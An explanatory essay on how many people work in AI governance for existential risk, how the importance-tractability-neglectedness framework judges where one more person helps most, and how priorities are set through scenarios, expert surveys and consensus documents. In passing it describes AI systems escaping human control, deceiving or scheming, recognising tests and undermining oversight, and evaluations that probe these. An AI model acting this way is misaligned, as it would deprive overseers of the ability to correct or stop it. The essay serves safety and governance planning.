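# Where more people are needed in AI governance for existential risk, and how to judge where one more person adds most

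## What AI governance work is, who does it and how many they are

AI governance is the laws, institutions, standards, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use advanced AI, and the work of making them. Much of it concerns everyday matters such as privacy or copyright. A smaller part concerns existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential, including by permanently losing control of its own future. Between several hundred and a few thousand people work on that part for a living. The range is wide mostly because people disagree about whom to count.

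### Why some people expect a catastrophe

The worry starts with AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, in great numbers and at high speed. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written by Zershaaneh Qureshi in February 2026 for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is a representative statement of this worry. There are three routes to disaster. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The second is misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses AI to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen that would once have taken a team of experts. The third is AI-enabled takeover by people, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize or entrench illegitimate power with far fewer human helpers than any earlier group would have needed.

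Many informed people doubt this. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has called the worry about extinction "preposterous". In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Qureshi cites, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%. The case for working on the problem depends more on the size of the possible loss than on any agreed probability.

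Technical safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Even if they found a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its developers, a company could still decline to use it, release a product despite a bad result, or keep the result from outsiders. Qureshi points out that the companies face commercial pressure to move fast without fully accounting for the risks they impose on everyone else. Governments can change those incentives. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026), a set of proposals for the United States, sorts the possible measures into seven areas, including giving officials more sight of what happens inside the companies, building up the government's own expertise, and developing verification technology so that parties who distrust each other could still make an agreement. The limits of technical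 work are even clearer for takeover by people, since an AI that obeys its operator perfectly doesn't protect anyone from the operator. Governance also depends on technical work, because a law that requires safety tests needs good tests to be effective.

### Kinds of work and kinds of employer

Governance researchers work out which rules would help and whether they are feasible. Drafters, mostly lawyers, legislators' staff and officials, turn those conclusions into bills, technical standards or regulators' guidance. Advocates work directly to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy, through anything from private lobbying to street protest. Once a rule exists, government has to carry it out, mainly through the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

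Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, have their own policy staff, who write internal safety rules and deal with governments. Evaluators test what the models can do. The best known outside the companies is METR, a US nonprofit. Its staff check whether a model can complete long tasks alone, find and exploit security flaws, acquire resources or undermine safety measures (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Engineers do this work and policymakers rely on it, so it is hard to class as either a technical or a governance job. Managers, recruiters, and finance and events staff run the organisations, and grantmakers decide which projects a foundation pays for.

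The employers are think tanks and other nonprofits, universities, campaign groups, governments, companies and foundations. A single employer may do several kinds of work. For example, a think tank may employ researchers, a lobbyist and an operations manager, and a government institute may both run laboratory-style tests and write guidance.

### One idea, from paper to rule

Outside review of company safety promises shows how these jobs connect. Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Company policy staff write these documents, and by default the company also judges whether it has kept to them. During 2025, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked on an alternative. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes frameworks for "third-party compliance reviews", in which an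 independent party checks whether a company is honouring its commitments.

By June 2026 the same idea was in legislation. SB 315, which Illinois had recently passed, provides for audits of whether a company follows its own framework. A federal discussion draft by US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went further. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would have CAISI license the auditors, who would also judge whether the company's measures were adequate to the danger. The drafting matters a good deal here, because the released text had no way to make a company act on an auditor's advice, though an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version to be introduced would have one.

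Advocates then split over whether to back it. The draft would have barred states from passing their own laws on AI model development for three years. Supporters thought federal machinery was worth accepting that restriction, because waiting for a friendlier Congress would lose time. This is an argument about a policy window, a short period in which a policy that was politically impossible can pass. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and the Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical too.

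California is further along with a simpler rule. Its law SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports alongside new models. When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, a watchdog group, The Midas Project, argued that the company may have broken the law by publishing none, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Before there can be a penalty, someone in the state attorney general's office, which enforces the law, has to read the evidence and decide whether to bring a case. The think tank, the campaigners and the watchdog also need grantmakers to fund them and managers to run them.

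GovAI's work may have influenced the Illinois bill that came after it, or both may have been responses to the same obvious weakness in the companies' promises. The order of events doesn't establish which. The same uncertainty makes it hard to work out what a single researcher or lobbyist achieved.

### McAleese's headcount

The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists every AI safety organisation that turned up in a search and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTE) each one has. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. McAleese based the estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's published output, and describes the final figure for each as "an intuitive guess".

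The September 2025 table has 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTE. McAleese's revised text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE, but the table beneath it still adds up to the older figures. Technical safety work came to 604 FTE at organisations then active. Adding up the non-technical table by McAleese's own categories gives this:

| Category | Organisations | FTE | Largest employer |
|---|---|---|---|
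| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office (50) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | Pause AI (20) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Whistleblower support | 1 | 5 | The AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |
| Watchdog | 1 | 1 | AI Lab Watch (1) |

These categories don't separate the kinds of work very well. The "governance" category includes both GovAI, which mainly does research, and government offices. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, is listed under research. METR is in the technical list, and the UK's AI Security Institute is in both the technical and non-technical lists, with 50 FTE in the first and 25 in the second. The table does show that the employers are small. The median organisation has eight FTE, so one or two hires can visibly change what it does.

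In 2022 McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE, which would mean that technical work doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold. Some of the apparent non-technical growth must be organisations that the first search missed. McAleese's fitted trend for non-technical staff is about 30% a year, and working back at that rate from 500 gives a little under 230 for 2022, more than twice the earlier estimate. But a fair amount of the growth is real, since 20 of the 45 organisations date from 2023 or later, and they hold 195 of the 489 FTE. Three of them are government bodies with an estimated 85 FTE between them, but these are guesses made in 2025 and a poor guide to their staffing now. The number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar also grew, from the 45 McAleese found in 2022 to over 300 by 2025.

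### Who is missing, and who shouldn't be there

Critics found some counts too high and others too low. The Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge is listed at 25 FTE, but its work ranges across ethics and the humanities. One of its own researchers suggested that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to the risks from transformative AI, which would cut the figure to about six. McAleese counted 10 technical FTE at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, while a staff member there put the number at around 18. The non-technical table also lists ten FTE each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but omits Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

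Academics are probably the largest omission. A professor who works full-time on the problem but belongs to no AI safety organisation isn't counted, and neither are that professor's students. McAleese had raised this earlier in a comment under *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, suspecting that academic work had grown faster than the new organisations. Chinese research institutes are another gap, and critics suggested searching there first. A search there would probably find more university researchers than staff of independent nonprofits. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, from October 2026, reports growing technical research in China but almost no money for independent groups, and few paid posts outside an underfunded PhD track.

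One reader of McAleese's post tried to estimate the undercount. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for 2016 had risen above 100. The reader argued that if recounts keep adding people who were missed, today's total is probably too low by 50 to 100%. The argument is clever, but I would not rely on it.

McAleese changed the method between the two counts. In the old model, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. In the new one, each has its present size from the year it began, which by itself raises the estimates for the early years. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010.

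Later counts are partial. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had the firm Glass.ai search public profiles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The search found 373 people, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026). Anthropic had 119 of them, compared with the 40 technical FTE in McAleese's list. Glass.ai's wide definition included security work, temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, but three of the companies still said the numbers were too low. Few of these people would count as governance staff under any definition.

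In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS, a research training programme, tried to map the whole field from public information. MATS was expected to publish the results later in the year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describe some of the difficulties. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a simple headcount would have included that person four times. A scholarship programme for young researchers spent perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI. The notes also show two problems in McAleese's table. It omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group that had 34 employees by 2026, enough to make it the third-largest employer in the table. It also lists ten FTE for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which according to the contractor is a network of existing institutions with no staff of its own.

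### Two different things to count

Most of these disputes arise from a choice between counting only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations and counting everyone who does relevant work. A trade official who writes export rules for AI chips appears only in the second count. The choice can change the total severalfold. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* estimated that 400 people worked directly on the problem, with a range of 200 to 1,000, and that roughly 800 more worked in complementary roles.

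Qureshi thinks McAleese's count of 1,100 is probably too low and estimates that "a few thousand" people do technical or governance work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader of his newsletter he was confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems with the wrong goals. He added that many of the other risks get less attention. Both estimates are informed judgements and aren't based on a published list. If governance had the same share of this larger group as it has of McAleese's, it would have between one and two thousand people, but that share is a guess.

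The first count is the better guide to the job market and to how fast a community is growing. The second count is the relevant one for judging whether a problem lacks people, because a civil servant's work counts whatever their office is called. The second is also easier to inflate, because much of the work called "responsible AI" has little to do with catastrophe.

Even the larger estimate is small compared with the number of people working on other causes. Qureshi notes that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and concludes that each additional person working on AI risk can make a bigger difference. This argument relies on neglectedness, which is how few people or resources a problem has relative to its size. It also depends on tractability, which is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve, since ten more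 lobbyists achieve little if legislators won't listen.

Someone choosing a job needs a narrower measure, marginal value, which is the good that one more person or dollar does given what others are already doing. A person's marginal value in a role depends partly on replaceability, which is how much of the same work someone else would have done if they had not taken the role, and on personal fit, which is how productive they would be compared with others who might fill it. A capable researcher who narrowly beats an equally capable rival to a think-tank post may add almost nothing there, even if few people work in the field.

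## Measuring a gap: importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe what the world would have been like with one more policy researcher in it, so marginal value is hard to estimate directly. The usual approach is to estimate three simpler quantities and multiply them: importance (how much is at stake in a problem), tractability and neglectedness. The approach comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many critics of the approach belong to the same movement.

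According to the EA Forum's entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, which draws on articles from 2012 and 2018, presents the criteria as questions for an investigator. How many individuals does the problem affect, and how deeply? Do donors, businesses and governments already give it enough attention? Could philanthropic money contribute to significant progress? In one of the foundation's examples, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times the research funding. Cancer therefore gets around twelve times as much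 money per death, so an extra dollar should achieve more on tuberculosis unless progress there is much harder. Over the past decade the foundation has come to give importance significantly more weight. It gives tractability somewhat less because it has found tractability difficult to predict over the medium term.

### The formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three questions into a product:

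good done ÷ extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person)

Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources per extra person. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra person. To estimate tractability, 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem would disappear if the effort aimed directly at it doubled. Neglectedness depends on the size of the field, since one more person increases a field of 50 by 2% and a field of 500 by 0.2%.

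Problems can differ by factors of thousands on each measure, so 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. The scores can then be added instead of multiplied. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 gets 6. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident about which of two problems is better to work on if their totals differ by at least 4 points, a factor of 100. It treats a difference of 3 or less as a close call.

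By that standard, the dispute over how many people work on AI governance matters less than it might seem. Raising the estimate from McAleese's 500 to 2,000, the top of the looser guess, lowers the field's score by only 1.2 points.

### Why the value of one more person falls as a field grows

The formula is true by definition. It becomes a useful shortcut if tractability stays the same as a field grows, meaning that each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem. Economists would call this logarithmic returns.

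Let N be the number of people in a field and S the share of the problem they solve, and suppose that S = a + b ln N, where a and b are constants. Doubling N always adds b ln 2 to S, about 0.69b, whether the field has 50 people or 5,000. One more person solves a share equal to the slope of the curve, b/N, which is worth Vb/N if solving the whole problem is worth V. V is importance, b measures tractability and 1/N is neglectedness.

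Now take two invented fields that are equally important, where doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem in each:

| Field | People now | Solved by doubling | Solved by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 | 1% | 0.0029% |
| Small | 50 | 1% | 0.029% |
| Small, but a tenth as tractable | 50 | 0.1% | 0.0029% |

One more person does about ten times as much good in the small field. If the small field is a tenth as tractable, the advantage disappears. It also shrinks as more people join the small field. A funder who could pay for 50 people would solve 1% of the problem by putting them all in the small field and 0.14% by putting them all in the large one, a ratio of about seven. A tenfold difference is only two points on 80,000 Hours' scale, so even the original comparison is close by its rule.

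Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. Suppose a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, with a similar number at each level, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If people start with the easiest, each batch will take ten times as much effort as the one before and bring roughly the same benefit. Returns can be close to logarithmic even if people don't know which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, people work on 200 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the benefit of a further unit falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the 2 that logarithmic returns would give. With only 100 problems it falls by a factor of 1.4, because by then people have solved most of them and are concentrating on the few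 that remain.

The historical evidence is suggestive but comes mostly from science and industry. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt notes that US drug approvals show a similar pattern, though it has other possible explanations. He also suggests that the rule could cover lobbying for a range of related policy changes, but gives no data on lobbying.

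New fields may follow a different curve. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If progress in AI governance, a new field, also grows with the square root of N, the value of one more person falls only as 1/√N. In the example, one more person would then add about three times as much in the small field as in the large one, instead of ten times.

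### Does the formula tell anyone anything?

The last row of the table depends entirely on tractability, which 80,000 Hours says is usually the hardest of the three factors to score. Sasha Cooper argues in *Against neglectedness* (2017) that any quantity, even an irrelevant one, can be put into a fraction and cancelled out without changing the answer. Someone who knows what a doubling of effort would achieve must already have a good idea of what one more person would achieve, so Cooper questions the need to count the people already working on a problem. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, adds that the product of the factors equals expected value under idealised definitions, but the factors are then no longer rules of thumb, and most people probably don't use them that way.

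The best defence of the formula is that its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Few people could say how much good one more lawyer working on AI rules would do, but someone who knows the field could say what the existing lawyers haven't had time for, and so roughly what twice as many would get done. This works only if the estimate comes from knowledge of the field. If a person gives every problem the same default tractability, the formula reduces to importance divided by headcount.

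*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) also defends the framework by arguing that much of the criticism concerns the informal version and misses the formal one. That may be so, but the informal version is the one people use in conversation. Cooper describes repeatedly hearing people dismiss climate change with some variant of "it's not very neglected", as though that settled the matter. In a reply to Cooper's essay, 80,000 Hours said that, overall, it already considered the gap between AI and climate change narrower than a naive use of the scores would suggest.

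*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) points out that even where returns diminish, the less crowded field is not always the better one, because returns can start higher in the crowded field or fall more slowly there. Cooper expects returns to fall more slowly in bigger problems because they have more easy tasks. For example, building a robust system of global governance would take orders of magnitude more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so a thousand people would complete a much smaller share of its easy tasks. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which is how existing work changes the value of further work. Leverage can be positive, so it covers fields in which each new person makes the others more useful.

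Michael Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation frameworks*, objects that people usually choose between particular projects rather than causes, whereas the three factors are for assessing problems, not solutions. He recommends estimating what a project has achieved, judging how strong the evidence for that is, and asking whether new money would do as much as earlier money did. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is sensible where the data exist, but says they are often missing in political advocacy, where circumstances keep shifting, and in original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Much of AI governance is one or the other. The two approaches fit together fairly well in practice, since the formula can suggest which parts of the field to look at, and people can then use Dickens's questions to assess a specific job or grant.

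### How a headcount can mislead

**The field may be empty because the problem is hopeless.** 80,000 Hours notes that ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its causes. One reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. This difficulty should lower the tractability score in the formula, but people encouraged by an empty field can easily forget to check why it is empty. The warning sign is that people who understand the problem and could work on it have chosen not to, or have tried and left.

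An empty field is more promising when something other than difficulty explains why it is empty. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks that society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations, and that this leaves good opportunities for anyone who values them more. Difficulty also changes over time. Coefficient Giving was an early funder of the US campaign to allow more housebuilding, and cites it as a case where early investment in a seemingly intractable field succeeded. The campaign later won major reforms in New York and California. One success doesn't show how often such bets fail, but it is a reason to ask when people last tried to make progress in a field, especially in politics, where opportunities to change policy can arise suddenly.

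**Returns may rise until a team reaches a minimum size.** Saulius Šimčikas (2020) looked into animal welfare issues that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish. *A cause can be too neglected* explains that a newcomer to such a field has little competition but has to build knowledge from scratch, staff an organisation with beginners who have no mentors, and persuade supporters to care about something they have never heard of. Donny Feng argues that returns in most real fields follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off, and lists passing legislation among the things that need a large investment before they produce any benefit.

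Suppose it takes at least five people to monitor whether AI companies in some country obey a new law. Someone who joins a group of four makes the project possible, while someone who starts alone, with a 10% chance that four others will follow, will most likely achieve almost nothing. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases, and when the first person enters an empty field, the proportional increase is infinite. A commenter on Šimčikas's post suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of the size planned, since a large grant could cover the set-up costs and pay for further work, while a small one would all be spent on set-up.

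80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales, but it is unsure because the first people in a field also learn whether the problem is worth working on. It expects increasing returns to be more common within organisations than across whole problems. Many employers in AI governance are small enough for this to matter. If competent people at an organisation produce very little because they spend most of their time on fundraising and administration, that would be evidence of increasing returns.

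Cooper describes a more extreme case, the "clustered value problem", in which work yields almost nothing until it is complete. A bill that dies in committee, for example, protects nobody. If passing a bill takes a fixed amount of work, Cooper argues, every hour is equally valuable and diminishing returns are irrelevant. Cotton-Barratt had already addressed a version of this by assuming that nobody knows how much work is needed. If the answer is equally likely to be around 10, 100 or 1,000 person-years, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of success, and the expected value of one more person again falls as 1/N. The objection is therefore strongest when the threshold is known, as when a bill is two votes short.

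**The count may include the wrong people.** Most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research by people who don't think of themselves as working on ageing. 80,000 Hours usually leaves this indirect effort out of the headcount and accounts for it under tractability instead, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. This is consistent only if the scorer remembers to adjust tractability.

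Suppose 20 nonprofit researchers and 200 trade officials work on export rules for AI chips. Compared with a field of 500 people, this work looks 25 times as neglected if only the researchers count, but a little over twice as neglected if the officials count too. Counting everyone at an institute when only part of its work is relevant, as may have happened with the Leverhulme Centre, makes a field look less neglected than it is. If a total changes severalfold when people are counted by task instead of by organisation, it is too unreliable to support a claim of neglect.

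A field's resources include money as well as people. In its reply to Cooper, 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent, so that money arriving without people would make each extra person more useful. But if returns to these combined resources are logarithmic, the funding term drops out, and the value of one more person depends only on the number of people. New money makes people more valuable in this model only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

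**A crowded field can contain a neglected task.** Suppose 500 people work on ten equally valuable and tractable tasks, with 55 on each of nine tasks and five on the tenth. One more person is worth eleven times as much on the tenth task as on any of the others. Coefficient Giving says that donors who develop expertise in a crowded area can often find specific points where targeted funding still has a significant effect. Similarly, Feng says that an area can have plenty of money and still lack the particular expertise it needs.

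Anyone can make any problem look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as "combating malaria" does next to "global health". *Everything is neglected* adds that almost every cause gets less than it "should", so calling a cause neglected is trivial unless it is compared with something the donor might realistically choose instead. If the task is defined more narrowly, the benefit must be too. It would be a mistake to count only the people who write audit standards for AI companies and then credit them with the value of preventing every AI catastrophe.

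**Several independent voices can be worth more than one.** *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) argues that major moral victories have tended to come from broad coalitions and mass mobilisation, and less from a search for obscure causes. One objection is that plenty of broad coalitions lost. But duplication can help for a simple reason. Suppose a legislator's aide has to decide whether a technical claim about AI is true, and each group the aide asks is right 70% of the time. If the groups make their mistakes independently, the majority view is right 78% of the time with three groups and 84% with five, so extra groups help, though by less each time.

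If the groups all rely on the same paper or answer to the same funder, they may all make the same mistake, and five of them are then hardly better than one. This is a real possibility in a field where one funder holds senior positions at four organisations. Officials who keep asking who else holds a view probably need another independent source, even if the first group has covered the subject thoroughly. Other kinds of work can also become more valuable as more people do them. AI safety standards, one of Feng's examples, are more effective when more companies adopt them. Research and advocacy may also make each other more valuable.

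### Checks to run before calling an area neglected

1. Write the task down in one sentence, and use the same sentence to estimate the benefit and to count the people. Compare it with tasks of similar breadth that the same person or funder could really choose.

2. Search for people by what they do, including officials, company staff, academics and people working in other languages, and give the result as a range. 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

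3. Find out why so few people do the work. 80,000 Hours asks whether there is any reason to expect markets, governments and other people trying to do good to leave the problem unsolved. People who considered the work and turned it down, or who did it and stopped, are the best ones to ask.

4. Describe what the next person would do in their first year, and who would act differently as a result. If the honest answer is that one person could do nothing useful, work out how many it would take and whether the others are likely to come.

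5. Estimate how many people will be there by the time the newcomer is ready. At the 30% annual growth McAleese fitted for non-technical staff, a field grows by about 70% during a two-year degree. With logarithmic returns, that cuts the value of one more person by about 40%.

6. Redo the comparison with twice the headcount and a tenth of the tractability. Together these cut the estimate by a factor of 20, so an area that was ten times better than the alternative falls behind it, while one that was a hundred times better is still ahead by a factor of five.

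## How priority areas are identified, and how far the methods can be trusted

Those checks apply to areas someone has already identified. People in the field find new ones in four main ways. They imagine how AI development could go and work back to what each future would require, ask specialists to score a list of topics, negotiate a joint document, or poll leaders about where more effort should go. All four rely on judgement, and none involves counting the people already doing the work, so the results are better evidence that an area matters than that it is short of people.

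### Working back from scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Both work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has shifted its focus towards policy since 2023. They rate each scenario on four dangers, the last of which is lock-in, where harmful values or a lasting global dictatorship become permanent:

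| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
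| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

For each scenario they ask what would have to be true for it to work, what is most likely to go wrong, and how the world could move from there to something safer. A halt, for example, would fail if governments couldn't tell whether a known data centre was training a banned model, so someone has to work out how to monitor the chips, perhaps with devices built into them, international inspections or satellite images. That points to a need for hardware engineers and people who understand arms inspections.

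The result is a list of about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher label the ones that suit people inside the US government or the AI companies, and show which scenarios each of the 18 most important questions would help with. Six of the 18 bear on all four scenarios:

- trends in the computing power that frontier AI needs
- building a common understanding of the risks
- emergency response plans
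- security for the companies' algorithmic secrets
- forecasting what models will be able to do
- measuring the US lead

These are safer choices for someone who doesn't know which future is coming. If the four scenarios are equally likely, an answer worth 5 units in all of them has an expected value of 5, compared with 2.5 for an answer worth 10 units in one and nothing in the others.

The list depends heavily on the authors' beliefs, which they set out in an appendix. They think that a halt is feasible, that making AI systems pursue the intended goals is a hard technical problem, and that defences will often fail against AI-enabled attacks, especially biological ones. Someone who thinks no government would agree to a halt would drop a large part of the agenda. The list also depends on the choice of scenarios. All four describe how states and companies deal with one another, so takeover by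 a small group is treated as a risk within them and has no scenario of its own.

### Scoring by experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

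They ranked 76 areas. These are the top four and the bottom three, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models can deceive, scheme, persuade people and recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
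| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 74 | Why performance can worsen and then improve again as models grow (double descent) | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions a training method tends to favour (implicit bias) | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | How a model's error changes as training adjusts it (loss landscapes) | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

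The bottom three areas are all theory about why neural networks learn as they do. The broad pattern, with testing and monitoring near the top and theory near the bottom, is more believable than the exact order because the pattern is based on many areas, while one person's rating can change the order. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, the area would have scored 18.4 and ranked sixth.

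Health researchers have more experience with this kind of exercise and often use the CHNRI (Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative) method, in which experts score research ideas against set criteria. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) studied how stable the group's opinion is by drawing samples of 15 to 90 people from a pool of 91 scorers. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, which used 42 scorers, reports that experience and simulations suggest collective opinion converges considerably at about 40 scorers. In the AI survey, no area had more than 16 raters, and most had fewer than ten.

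Many of the raters may have been judging their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited lead authors of important papers in each area, and because the answers were anonymous, they couldn't check whether people favoured their own work. All but one of the 53 raters found at least one area both important and tractable. Their optimism may be well founded, but researchers asked whether $10 million would help their field are likely to say yes anyway.

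The definitions affect the results too. A disaster that kills 100 people is far from an existential one, so an area can score well without doing much about extinction. The two-year limit counts against work that takes longer. Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and finished 44th.

This survey is less useful for choosing work in governance than its title suggests. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left policy out, and only 7% of the respondents who described their background were policy specialists. They also dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including all four areas under accountability, such as auditing and ways to reduce the concentration of power. Their absence from the ranking is not evidence for or against their merit. It might weakly suggest neglect, since the invitations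 were spread fairly evenly across categories, but machine learning academics dominated the sample and may have skipped subjects outside their field.

### Agreeing on a document

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting of AI scientists, company staff and officials to update the previous year's list of research priorities. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were among the lead writers of the update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The draft drew on other recent lists of priorities and on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that 29 governments back. A steering committee and all participants commented over several rounds, and the writers aimed to keep the points of broad agreement. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

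The document groups research into four areas without ranking them: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling those systems after release, and societal resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from misuse and failures. Societal resilience became a separate area in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The document also now gives more weight to misuse, to models that anyone can download and modify, and to AI systems that can recognise a test or undermine oversight.

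Policy research was again out of scope, but some of the technical judgements have clear implications for it. For instance, the writers consider the science on AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacle. Someone who can draft a standard, or get companies to adopt one, would probably add more than another machine learning researcher. More generally, the writers note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Technical researchers have little reason to play down the value of technical research, so this is fairly good evidence that governance is a bottleneck.

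A text that needs the approval of rival companies and countries will tend to leave out anything divisive. It is unlikely to propose a global halt, for example, even if a halt would be a good idea. The contributors could also endorse the same list while disagreeing strongly about which priority is most urgent. A consensus document is therefore useful for finding work that few people would oppose, but much less useful for choosing between the priorities it lists.

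### Polling leaders

Leaders of organisations often know what work is going undone, so one way to identify priorities is to ask them where the next dollar or hire would help most. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, did this in February 2026, before the meeting. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

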